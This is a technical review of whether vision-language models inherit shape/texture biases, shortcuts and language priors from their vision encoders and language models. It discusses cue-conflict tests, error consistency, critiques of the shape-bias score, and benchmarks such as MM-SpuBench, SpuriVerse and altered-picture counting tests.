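# Do multimodal AI systems inherit misaligned biases from their vision and language components?

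## What is a cue preference, and when is it misaligned?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to read scanned documents, describe photographs, browse the web and support medical diagnosis. Most contain a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, and a language model, which predicts text. These two large parts are first trained separately, and each learns to rely on some kinds of evidence more than others. An encoder may tell animals apart by their fur more than by their outline. A language model gives "yellow" a high probability after "the banana is", whatever color a particular banana is.

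Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* how "(potentially misaligned) biases and cue preferences behave under multi-modal fusion". Fusion is where and how a network combines information from different kinds of input. The study covers low-level visual biases, not social ones, and notes that vision models have many biases, only a few of which are harmful. Classifying a photograph by the object in the foreground is a bias, and so is giving the centre of the image more weight than the edges, but hardly anyone objects to either because people do the same. "Bias" here means a systematic tendency and doesn't imply a fault, so calling a bias misaligned requires a further argument, and calling it inherited requires another.

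### How engineers join the parts

The most common vision encoders are CLIP and its close relatives. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang et al., 2024) describes how CLIP is trained. An image network and a text network start from random values and learn from 400 million captioned images collected from the web. At each step, the networks turn a batch of images and their captions into vectors, and the training procedure compares each image with every caption in the batch. The loss falls when an image's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from the others. This loss does not directly push the encoder to keep details that captions leave out, which is one way a cue preference can form before the encoder is connected to a language model.

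A projector, often a very small network, then maps the encoder's vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The image enters the language model as "visual tokens" alongside the words of the question. Finally, engineers fine-tune the combined model on images paired with questions and answers. In older recipes they froze the encoder, so any biases it had passed into the new system unchanged; in newer recipes they update it as well. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model of this type and explains that the design needs less new data and computation because its components have already been trained on trillions of tokens.

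The alternative is to train on several modalities (types of input) from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pre-training as training a single model from scratch on image patches interleaved with text, using next-token prediction with the loss counted only on the text. There are also intermediate designs. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kimi K3 keeps a vision encoder but trains it from scratch together with the rest of the network, while other recent models drop the encoder and feed patches straight into the shared network. It adds that most models still use a pretrained encoder. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards introducing vision early, on the grounds that adding it late forces visual signals to conform to an existing language space.

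The vocabulary for all this is a mess. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, offer formal definitions:

- Late fusion attaches encoders to a language model through projectors, and the language model never meets raw sensory input.
- Mid-fusion injects the encoders' output into a backbone built to handle several modalities jointly.
- Early fusion maps every modality into one embedding space and processes it all in a single transformer, with no separate encoder.

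But the Phi-4 report uses "mid-fusion" for a pretrained encoder whose output is projected into a pretrained language model, which is close to what An and colleagues mean by late fusion. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses "early fusion" for designs with a separate pretrained encoder. It also calls the Qwen models "native", while An and colleagues classify Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL as mid-fusion. For questions of inheritance, a model's label matters less than which of its parts were previously trained separately and whether later training changed them.

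### Cues, preferences and shortcuts

A cue is a feature of the input that can be used to reach an answer. The standard example comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a style-transfer algorithm to repaint a photograph of a cat with the texture from a close-up of elephant skin, so the outline pointed to "cat" and the surface to "elephant". ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three guesses was a cat. The experimenters also showed many such pictures to people and told them there was no right or wrong answer. The people overwhelmingly answered by shape.

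A cue preference is the tendency to follow one cue rather than another when both are present and they disagree. For shape and texture, the usual measure is shape bias, which is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. This ratio leaves out how often a model names neither. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe a model that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2%. It has the same shape bias as a model that names them in 80% and 20%, though it names neither in the other 90% of pictures. They also found that many of the original pictures show their cues poorly. In one, a keyboard repainted with elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard. When they asked people to name the textures, agreement between raters was only 0.29, compared with 0.73 for the shapes,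 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the apparent preference for shape, in people or in models, may just reflect textures that were hard to recognise.

A cue conflict shows which cue a network prefers, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary recognition depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, call this feature reliance and separate it from cue preference. Researchers measure reliance by removing a cue and seeing how far accuracy drops. Using this method, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) concluded that convolutional networks, the older family to which ResNet-50 belongs, rely mainly on local shape. Jiang and colleagues replied that the operations used to remove shape and texture had not damaged the images equally.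 Once they matched the damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which disrupts shape. The argument about reliance may well continue, but its outcome would not change which cue wins in a conflict. The answer "elephant" also doesn't prove that the network has lost the outline, because shape information can survive in a network's inner layers without deciding the output.

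A shortcut is narrower than a preference. It is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails outside it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and scored well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Position and shape fitted the training images equally well, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was the intended rule. By this definition, texture is a shortcut only where it stops predicting the category. Skin texture is good evidence for a classifier that will only be used on ordinary photographs of cats and elephants.

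The same distinctions apply to text. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a banana that someone has painted blue and is asked, "What colour is the banana?" One cue is the colour in the image, and the other is the word "banana", which makes "yellow" likely before the model has processed any image. This effect of the word is called the language prior. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the prior to the language-model component and treats it as the origin of language bias, the tendency of a combined model to put verbal cues ahead of visual evidence. The prior is often useful. If the photograph were in black and white, for example, "yellow" would be the best available answer.

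### Three standards that can disagree

Under one standard, a model's preference is misaligned if it differs from human perception. Gavrikov and colleagues mostly use this standard, as does much of the shape-and-texture literature. It is easy to apply because researchers can test people and models on the same images, but human perception is sometimes wrong. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anchored, Not Graded* that people systematically misjudge the slant of textured surfaces. A model that reproduced those errors would count as aligned under this standard, even though its judgements were wrong. Geirhos and colleagues made the related point in their paper on shortcuts that we may want something better than human judgement in medicine, or wherever safety is at stake.

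Another standard is whether the model gives more weight to the more reliable cue. The benchmark is an ideal observer, a mathematical model that weights each cue by its reliability. People often come close to it, though *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) cites experiments in which people gave vision more weight than its reliability justified. Applying this standard requires knowing how reliable each cue is in the setting at hand, which is often unknown. The cat with elephant skin illustrates the problem. In the study that introduced it, Geirhos and colleagues reported that a network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 86.4% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on images with scrambled textures reached 82.6% on ordinary images. The comparison is rough,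 because small patches can contain small shapes and the second network was tested on a kind of image it had never trained on. Still, these results are not strong evidence that a network trained on ImageNet misjudges the cues when it classifies the cat by its skin.

A model's choice between conflicting cues also doesn't reliably show which one it weights more heavily. Barua and colleagues found models that followed a text passage over an image, even though they gave the image more weight, because the passage supplied much stronger evidence.

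Under the remaining standard, a preference is misaligned if it departs from what the user or developer asked for. This is closest to the usual meaning of "alignment" in AI safety, but applying it requires knowing the user's or developer's purpose, which no image contains and people often leave unstated.

The same answer to a picture can be aligned by one of the three standards and misaligned by another. Suppose a customs inspector photographs a cat-shaped ornament covered in elephant hide and asks a model which animal the hide came from. She wants the answer "elephant". People who see such a picture without special instructions mostly say "cat", so a model that answered as they do would give her the wrong answer. Even when experimenters told people to ignore shape, the share of shape answers fell only from 96% to about 70%, as Gavrikov and colleagues recount.

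Suppose the picture comes from a wildlife camera in thick undergrowth, where leaves break up outlines and past records show that skin is the more reliable cue. A model that weighs cues by reliability would answer "elephant", while one that matches the human preference measured in the laboratory would still answer "cat". If the operator has told the model to report only outlines, perhaps to test a silhouette detector, then "cat" is the right response to the request, even if outlines have been very unreliable evidence.

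The blue banana is a simpler case. In good light, people say it is blue, the image is a more reliable cue than the language prior, and the questioner wants to know about this particular banana. A model that answers "yellow" is wrong by all three standards. That is a reason to treat errors from the language prior as faults, and to be more careful about calling a texture preference a fault.

### What "inherited" has to mean

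A combined model and its encoder may both favour texture even if the model did not inherit that preference from the encoder. Fine-tuning on similar photographs might have produced it anyway. A testable claim of inheritance has two parts: the component shows the preference on its own, and the combined system shows it because of that component. Researchers have four main tests, and the first three provide only indirect evidence about causation.

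The simplest method is to test the component and the full system on the same items. Gavrikov and colleagues did this with the repainted pictures. They had the encoder classify each picture by choosing the category label whose vector was closest to the image's vector, then gave the full model the same pictures as multiple-choice questions. Eight of the eleven models they compared used the same CLIP encoder, so the results show how much models can vary when the encoder is fixed. However, some of any gap between encoder and full model may come from the difference in test format. A language model cannot take this test because it cannot process the images, but researchers can record which answer it favours from the question alone.

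A component and a full system can have similar overall scores but fail on different items. Error consistency measures how often they are right or wrong on the same items, corrected for chance. Suppose an encoder and a full model are each right on 80% of items. If their errors were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the actual figure is 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect overlap and 0 is chance. High overlap is consistent with inheritance, but it could also occur because the two networks learned from similar data and the same pictures are hard for both.

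A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal vectors to test whether they contain some piece of information. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) applied one to a small model from the LLaVA-OneVision family, using pictures of animals with either four or five legs. The probe told the two apart 95.26% of the time from the encoder's vectors, while the complete model managed 49.71%, about the same as guessing. The model therefore failed even though its encoder had registered the extra leg. The paper concludes that the language model overrode the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. That may be right, but information could also have been lost in the projector, which comes after the vectors the probe read, and the probe was trained on this exact task.

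Changing only the encoder or the language model, and checking whether the preference changes too, comes closest to showing cause. Brown and colleagues stress that published models seldom allow this test because they differ in data, architecture and computation all at once. They therefore trained every model from scratch on the same data, with the same backbone and total computation, and varied only the visual part. Encoders pretrained in four different ways did about as well on visual questions as an encoder with no separate pretraining, provided pretraining took no more than 15% of the computation. This result covers only accuracy, and two equally accurate models can still answer differently when shown a cat with elephant skin texture. A cue-conflict test on models matched this way would be better evidence about inheritance than any comparison of published models.

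Joint training complicates all four tests. If engineers updated the encoder during fine-tuning, there are two versions to examine, and only a preference already present before fine-tuning can count as inherited. If they trained everything together from the start, there is no earlier component to inherit from, so a texture preference would have to be explained by the data, the architecture or the training objective.

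## Do vision-language models inherit the preferences of their vision encoders?

The most direct evidence concerns bias toward texture or shape, and it points to partial inheritance. On average, the vision-language models of 2023 and 2024 had almost the same shape bias as their encoders, though a few were several points higher or lower. The evidence on learned shortcuts covers newer models but is much weaker on where the shortcuts come from.

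### Where an encoder's preference comes from

Geirhos and colleagues measured the preference with 1,280 repainted pictures like the cat with elephant skin. They showed people each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed it with a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and asked them to choose one of 16 categories, such as car, clock or bear. They gave the same pictures to four image classifiers. The researchers used only objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly when shown separately, so a network that missed the shape in a repainted picture could still recognise the object in an ordinary photograph.

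The scoring uses two quantities:

Cue accuracy = shape accuracy + texture accuracy

Shape bias = shape accuracy / cue accuracy

Shape accuracy is the share of pictures for which the answer matches the shape, and texture accuracy is the share for which it matches the texture. Eighty of the 1,280 pictures combine a shape and a texture from the same category, which leaves 1,200 in which the two conflict. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an open vision-language model, has a cue accuracy of 82.6% and a shape bias of 59.2%, so about 587 of its answers match the shape, 404 match the texture and 209 match neither.

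People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. Geirhos and colleagues suspected the training data, because local texture is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. To test this, they restyled every ImageNet image after a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Because the architecture was the same, the original network's texture preference must have come largely from its training data.

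Architecture matters too, at least for encoders trained on captions. Gavrikov and colleagues measured the preference for shape in several versions of CLIP, using the same pictures. ViT-L/14, which many vision-language models use, scored about 60%. It is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. A CLIP model built on ResNet-50 scored only about 21%, slightly below the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, so learning from captions evidently doesn't guarantee a preference for shape. An encoder can also lose that preference. A ViT-L/14 CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 32.1%, compared with 59.8% for the original.

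In October 2026 there was new evidence that language can move an image network towards shape. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, trained ordinary image classifiers with help from a frozen language model. In their explicit method, the language model turns a description of each category into a vector. The training procedure then compares two tables, one of how similar the images in a batch are to each other in the classifier's vectors, and one of how similar their category descriptions are. The loss is

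L = L_cls + λ · (1/N²) · ‖S_v − S_l‖²

where L_cls is the usual classification loss, S_v and S_l are the two similarity tables for a batch of N images, and λ sets how much the second term counts. If the descriptions of a cat and a leopard are alike, the loss pushes images of cats and leopards closer together. The implicit method leaves the loss alone and inserts a frozen block of a language model between the image network and the final classifier.

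On pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, both methods markedly shifted answers from texture to shape. They also reduced reliance on shortcuts but did not eliminate it. In one test, the training photographs mostly showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The standard classifier recognised 12.5% of waterbirds photographed on land, compared with 18.2% under explicit guidance and 20.2% under implicit guidance. Gowda and colleagues used a different optimiser for the implicit method, so some of its effect may be due to the optimiser rather than to language.

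These results are compatible with the low score of CLIP's ResNet-50, because web captions and category descriptions are different kinds of supervision, and CLIP is trained only to match each image to its own caption. But Gowda and colleagues studied classifiers trained on labelled images, not encoders from vision-language models. It is not known whether a language model joined to one of their networks would keep the new preference for shape.

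### Eleven models and their own encoders

Gavrikov and colleagues gave the repainted pictures to a broad set of vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024. In one task, the model chose among 16 lettered categories. In the other, it wrote a short description, which a separate text model matched to the nearest category. Nineteen models followed the multiple-choice instructions. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, except for GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, which scored 47.9%. Among the models that managed both tasks, average shape bias was similar, at 61.6% for multiple choice and 63.9% for descriptions.

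Twelve of the nineteen models scored higher than the vision encoder CLIP ViT-L/14, which scored 60%, so the paper's abstract describes a tendency towards shape that differs from "what a plain vision encoder would do". However, some of the twelve use a different encoder. The encoder in both InstructBLIP models scores about 66% by itself, so part of their high score comes from the encoder.

It is fairer to compare each model with its own encoder, as Gavrikov and colleagues did for eleven models. The table gives each encoder's shape bias, how much that bias changes in the full model, and the error consistency between encoder and model. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change (p < 0.05).

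| Model | Encoder alone | Change in shape bias, in points | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 60% | +1.5 | 0.768 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 60% | +4.2* | 0.735 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 60% | −0.2 | 0.675 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 60% | −2.7 | 0.709 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 60% | −3.9* | 0.671 |
| MoE-LLaVA Phi2 | 60% | −0.3 | 0.734 |
| MoE-LLaVA Qwen | 60% | +3.0 | 0.514 |
| MoE-LLaVA StableLM | 60% | −0.8 | 0.731 |
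| InstructBLIP FLAN-T5-XL | 66% | +1.8 | 0.737 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 66% | +7.4* | 0.787 |
| Emu2-Chat | 62% | −9.5* | 0.610 |

Five models moved towards shape and six towards texture, and the mean change is close to zero. The typical size of the change is about three points, compared with a gap of more than 70 points between an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and people. Only four changes are statistically significant, two in each direction. The table fits a simple account in which the full model mostly keeps its encoder's preference and the rest of the system adds a few points of variation. It doesn't support the idea that joining an encoder to a language model generally makes it favour shape.

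That variation is sometimes real. The two InstructBLIP models share an encoder but use different language models, and their scores differ by 5.6 points. The size of the language model doesn't explain such differences, since the larger one was associated with more shape answers in LLaVA-1.5 but fewer in LLaVA-NeXT. Further training on human feedback also made little difference in the two LLaVA models where Gavrikov and colleagues could check.

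A result from partway through training makes the encoder a more likely source of the shared preference. LLaVA-1.5's training has two stages. The first updates only the connector between the encoder and the language model, and the second updates the language model as well. Gavrikov and colleagues tested the 7B version after each stage and found that its descriptions had a shape bias of 61.8% after the first and 61.4% after the second. The preference was therefore present before the language model had learned anything from images. The connector could have contributed, and the first-stage descriptions were repetitive and noisy, but the encoder alone scores about 60%, which makes it the obvious candidate.

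The error-consistency scores also suggest more inheritance than Gavrikov and colleagues infer from them. They counted every answer other than the shape as an error, and they took the highest score, 78.7%, to mean that at least 20% of decisions could differ from the encoder's. But error consistency is corrected for chance, so it isn't a percentage of matching answers. For InstructBLIP with Vicuna, which has that score, the encoder names the shape in 57.6% of pictures and the full model in 53.3%. Two unrelated systems with those rates would both name the shape or both miss it in about half of the pictures, so a score of 0.787 means they agree in this sense on about 89%. The same calculation gives about 76% for the lowest score in the table. These percentages may still overstate how often the answers are identical, because two systems that both miss the shape can give different wrong answers.

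The three encoders in the table all have shape biases between 60% and 66%, so the comparison doesn't show how closely a full model would follow an encoder with a very different preference. One way to test this would be to build a vision-language model on CLIP's ResNet-50, which has a shape bias of 21%, and train it the same way as a LLaVA model. The case for inheritance would be very strong if the full model also scored near 21%, whereas a score near 60% would mean the language model or the joint training had raised the shape bias.

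### Does the language model make the final choice?

Gavrikov and colleagues argue that the vision encoder passes on a flexible representation containing both shape and texture cues, and that the language model then suppresses one of them. In their words, "the actual biasing happens in the LLM".

Their main evidence is how confident the models were. Each multiple-choice option is a single letter, so the probability of each letter shows how strongly the model favours that category. In the three models they examined, almost all of the probability went to one option and almost none to the option for the other cue. If a model were undecided between "cat" and "elephant", it should rank "elephant" second when it ranks "cat" first. But in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second-ranked option did not match the conflicting cue in 70.7% of cases.

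The confidence result is weaker than it looks. A language model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exaggerates differences. If two options have scores of 10 and 5, softmax gives them 99.3% and 0.7%, even though the second option still has considerable support. So the model can be nearly certain in its output even if both cues survive until the last step. The encoder may also be no less decisive. Multiplying its similarity scores by a large enough number before applying softmax would make its probabilities nearly binary too.

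The difference in test format is a wider problem for the comparison. The encoder only had to match each picture to the nearest label, whereas the full model had to understand an instruction and connect each letter to a category. Even small changes to the encoder's test affect its score. When Gavrikov and colleagues averaged over 80 phrasings instead of using the bare category name, the shape bias of the encoder used in Emu2-Chat rose from 62.5% to 65.6%. This rise of 3.1 points is about as large as the typical difference in the table. It can't explain why Emu2-Chat scored 9.5 points lower than its encoder, because that gap would have been larger with the 80 phrasings.

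Which option ranks second is better evidence, because softmax changes the size of the gaps between options but not their order. If the encoder usually ranked the conflicting cue second and the language model usually didn't, something after the encoder must have weakened that cue. Running the same count on the encoder's similarity scores would test this. A linear probe on successive layers of the language model could then show where the cue becomes hard to recover, or whether it stays recoverable through the last layer but doesn't determine the answer.

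Texture information often seems to survive in the visual tokens. Some models give more texture answers when the prompt asks about texture, so the information can't have disappeared from their tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the second training stage left the shape bias almost unchanged but raised the share of descriptions that mentioned exactly one of the 16 categories from 54.1% to 73.8%. In this model at least, training the language model seems to have made it name a single category more often, without much changing whether that category matched the shape or the texture.

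### Problems with the shape-bias score

All of these comparisons depend on a score that Kim and colleagues criticised in March 2026. Their simplest objection is that the ratio leaves out how often a model recognises neither cue. To show that this matters in practice, they reduced the numerical precision of ResNet classifiers in steps from 32 bits to 2. As precision fell, the original test showed a growing preference for shape, but their new test showed that the networks were getting worse at recognising both cues.

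Because shape bias is a ratio, it can also be higher in a full model than in its encoder even when the full model names the shape less often. InstructBLIP with Vicuna has the largest shift towards shape in the table, yet it named the shape in 53% of pictures, compared with 58% for its encoder. Its shape bias rose because its texture answers fell much more, from 29% to 19%. MoE-LLaVA Qwen is a more extreme case, with cue accuracy 24 points lower than its encoder's and a shape bias three points higher. These increases are therefore weak evidence that joining the language model made either system better at using shape.

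Kim and colleagues also found that the shape and texture cues overlap. How well networks recognised each category from the shape in repainted pictures correlated with how well they recognised it from edge drawings, but not from silhouettes. Performance on the textures also correlated with performance on the shape tests, which suggests that the transferred textures carry some shape. For instance, a close-up of a keyboard supplies a texture made of small rectangular keys.

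Another criticism is that the original test considers only a small set of candidate categories, although a classifier trained on ImageNet has 1,000. For convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues report average accuracies of 4% for shape and 21% for texture when every category is available, and 20% and 30% when the choice is restricted. Under the formula, those averages give a shape bias of 16% with every category and 40% with the restricted set. This problem is less worrying for vision-language models, because their free descriptions and multiple-choice answers gave similar scores. That comparison is not a complete check, since the text model still had to assign each description to one of the 16 categories.

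The amount of texture in a picture also affects the shape-bias score. Repainting covers the background along with the object, so a cat with elephant skin stands in front of more elephant skin. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background and left the object unchanged. Shape-bias scores rose even though the pictures contained the same shape information. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as other networks had gained from training on stylised images. Gavrikov and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they degraded whole pictures. Adding noise, which destroys fine texture, raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias to 89.5%. Cutting the pictures into patches and shuffling them, which destroys outlines, lowered it to 8.4%.

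To replace the original test, Kim and colleagues assembled 6,000 images from 20 categories, half of them easy to recognise by shape and half by texture. The images isolate each cue as far as possible. A model ranks all the possible answers for each image and scores 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. Averaging these scores gives the model's sensitivity to shape and its sensitivity to texture, and its preference for each cue is that cue's share of the two sensitivities combined. By this measure, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, which is almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original test. Models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, clearly prefer shape, which the original test mostly misses.

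The new test better measures what a model can recognise, but it tests each cue separately, so it can't show which cue the model follows when they conflict. A network could recognise pure shapes and pure textures equally well and still classify by texture whenever the two conflict. The new figure for ResNet-50 therefore does not refute the finding of Geirhos and colleagues, though it does make "ResNet-50 prefers texture" a much narrower claim than it once seemed.

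After these criticisms, the claim that vision-language models prefer shape in general looks weak, because a score of 60% would have been different with less texture in the background. The similarity between full models and their encoders is better supported, because both were tested on the same flawed pictures and most of the pairs had high cue accuracy. The contrast between the two versions of CLIP, at 60% and 21%, is also better supported, because Gavrikov and colleagues tested them in the same way and both recognised at least one cue in more than 70% of pictures. The individual shifts of a few points are the least reliable, and anyone citing them should give the shape and texture accuracies separately.

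We can't infer the shape bias of a current vision-language model from these results. The full models in the comparison are from 2023 and early 2024, and Kim and colleagues tested only vision networks in 2026. Many newer recipes also train the encoder further. CLIP's shape bias dropped after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which suggests that an encoder's original score may be a poor guide after further training.

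### Shortcuts learned from images

Texture and shape are convenient to test, but real images contain many other cues that can mislead a model. Photographs of microwaves usually show kitchens, for example, so a network trained on them may use the kitchen to recognise the microwave. A vision-language model could inherit such a shortcut because its encoder either learned to favour the misleading cue or discarded the detail that would correct the mistake.

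A vision-language model can't use visual detail that its encoder discards. Researchers call two photographs a CLIP-blind pair if they look different to people but CLIP gives them almost the same vector. A language model that receives only CLIP's output has almost no information to tell the two apart, however capable it is, so it will tend to give the same answer to both. Training the language model for longer can't recover the missing detail. *MM-SpuBench* (2024), a benchmark of misleading correlations, cites *Eyes Wide Shut?* by Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) for the finding that CLIP's training objective often leads encoders to miss important visual details. This differs from inheriting a preference, where both cues reach the language model but one outweighs the other. A model can also miss a detail that its encoder preserved. In the pictures of five-legged animals, a linear probe found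 the extra leg in the encoder's vectors, but the full model still missed it.

*MM-SpuBench* also contains a formal argument that shortcuts spread from the image side to the combined model. Take an object in an image, a question about it, and the right answer c. The argument splits the image into core features x, which matter for the answer, and other features that don't, and does the same for the text, with core features y. A misleading attribute z, such as the presence of a kitchen, is one that the image and the text may share but the right answer doesn't depend on. The argument then makes two assumptions about the data:

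- In images, z goes strongly with the answer: p(z | c, x) ≫ p(z | x).
- In text, it hardly does: p(z | c, y) ≈ p(z | y).

If image and text are also only weakly correlated, then according to the argument, p(z | x, y, c) ≫ p(z | x, y). For example, if kitchens and microwaves tend to appear together in photographs, adding neutral text doesn't remove that correlation, and a model trained on both can still learn it.

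The conclusion is plausible, but it concerns correlations in data, not parts of a network. A model trained on images and text together from the start, with no pretrained encoder, would encounter the same correlation and could learn the same shortcut. So the argument shows that adding text doesn't necessarily remove a visual shortcut, but it doesn't show that the shortcut came from the encoder. The assumption about text is also doubtful. It relies on language being varied, but people also write about microwaves and kitchens together, and the word "banana" makes "yellow" likely without any image.

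The benchmark itself is a more useful test because it uses only photographs that a CLIP encoder misclassified, drawn from several collections of difficult images. For the 2,400 questions, the correct category had to be outside CLIP's top three or five guesses but within its top 10 or 40, depending on the collection. GPT-4V then helped write four-option multiple-choice questions, describing the object through misleading attributes and its position in the picture. If full models simply inherited CLIP's mistakes, those built on this encoder should do badly throughout.

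The small vision-language models did inherit their encoders' preferences. LLaVA-NeXT (listed in the benchmark as LLaVA-v1.6) uses the same CLIP encoder. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, it answered 32.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 50.1% with a 13-billion-parameter language model and 74.7% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The encoder's top prediction was wrong for all of these images, but its vectors evidently contained enough information for a larger language model to answer most of the questions.

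This is evidence against strict inheritance of errors, though some of the improvement may have little to do with vision. The question mentions where the object is and offers only four descriptions, which makes it much easier than picking the right category from a long list. A small language model may also score badly because it struggles with a complicated question. The result still shows that a system can answer correctly when its encoder misclassifies an image, provided the right answer is recoverable from the encoder's vectors.

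Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with the errors of a full model instead. They collected 11,225 questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and asked GPT-4o which errors might come from a misleading correlation. Human reviewers accepted 194 of its suggestions. In one example, a person carries an umbrella in visible sunlight and the model says the weather is rainy. For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the case only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points higher on the images without the feature, which left 124 distinct correlations. The most common kinds involved a visually dominant object that drew the model away from the right part of the scene, and objects that often appear together.

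All fifteen models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the original images. The best closed model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1%, and two open models scored 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the fifteen scored between 64% and 85%. The original images exaggerate the weakness because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o got wrong. The generated images are a somewhat fairer test for models that played no part in the selection. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 50.0% and 51.5% on the generated images, compared with 85.5% and 82.0% on ordinary questions. These were strong models in 2025, so shortcuts persisted beyond the generation that Gavrikov and colleagues tested, although newer models may have improved.

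Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on examples of some correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out original images rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on original images, and to 78.4% after training on generated ones. They take this as a sign that the model had learned a general skill: ignoring shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. The test was small, covering about 25 correlations (a fifth of the 124), and the training reduced general performance by about 14%.

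Those results fit about as well with a model learning to avoid whichever option seems most obvious, since the tempting answer is wrong in every training example. This strategy would also work on new correlations of the same kind, but it would cause errors on ordinary questions, where the obvious option is usually right. The same doubt applies to prompting. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when the prompt warned that the image might contain misleading features. The model may have used the sunlight as evidence, or it may just have ruled out "rainy" as the obvious answer.

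A better score after fine-tuning also doesn't show which component contained the shortcut. Yang and colleagues tested complete models but didn't test each encoder on the same images, so their benchmark shows that the shortcuts exist but not where they came from. For example, an encoder could have learned to associate umbrellas with rain from photographs, but a language model could have learned the same association from text, without processing an image.

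## Does the language model's prior knowledge override what the encoder sees?

The language model's prior knowledge sometimes overrides the visual evidence, but mostly when the model has trouble extracting that evidence. Leading models of 2025 almost always answered that a five-legged dog had four legs, but models shown a purple banana usually answer that it is purple.

This problem existed before these models. Early systems for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image, could score well while largely ignoring the image. If most training questions beginning "What sport is" have the answer "tennis", a system can learn to answer "tennis" from the first three words. Goyal, Khot and colleagues responded in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017) with a balanced dataset, which pairs a question with two similar images that have different answers. A system that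 uses only the question gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong. Balancing removes the reward for ignoring the image in that dataset, but it doesn't erase what a language model already learned from text, such as how many legs a dog has.

### Altered pictures of familiar things

*Vision Language Models are Biased* tests this stored knowledge with altered pictures, such as a bird with three legs, an Adidas shoe with four stripes or a flag with a star missing. Its questions are neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier benchmarks often put a misleading statement in the question, which could have caused the errors. The five models tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05% over seven kinds of task, and 75.70%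 of their answers would have been correct for the normal version. They did worst on game boards and animals. On animals, their accuracy was 2.12%, and 94.14% of their wrong answers gave the usual number of legs.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures doesn't show that the models can count, because they could have answered from memory. Weak counting probably contributed to the failures. Accuracy was only 22.44% on a task that used grids of dots and tally marks, which the models could not have memorised because the researchers had invented them. Many answers matched the pattern in the neighbouring cells, which is a bias towards a visual cue rather than a language prior. Moondream-2B, a small model trained explicitly to count, got 74.36% of the animal questions right, so better counting can evidently overcome the prior.

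Removing the background also had a large effect. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. But a model that stops following the prior doesn't necessarily start reading the picture correctly. Familiar answers fell by 41 points while accuracy rose by only 21, so other wrong answers replaced about half of the lost familiar ones.

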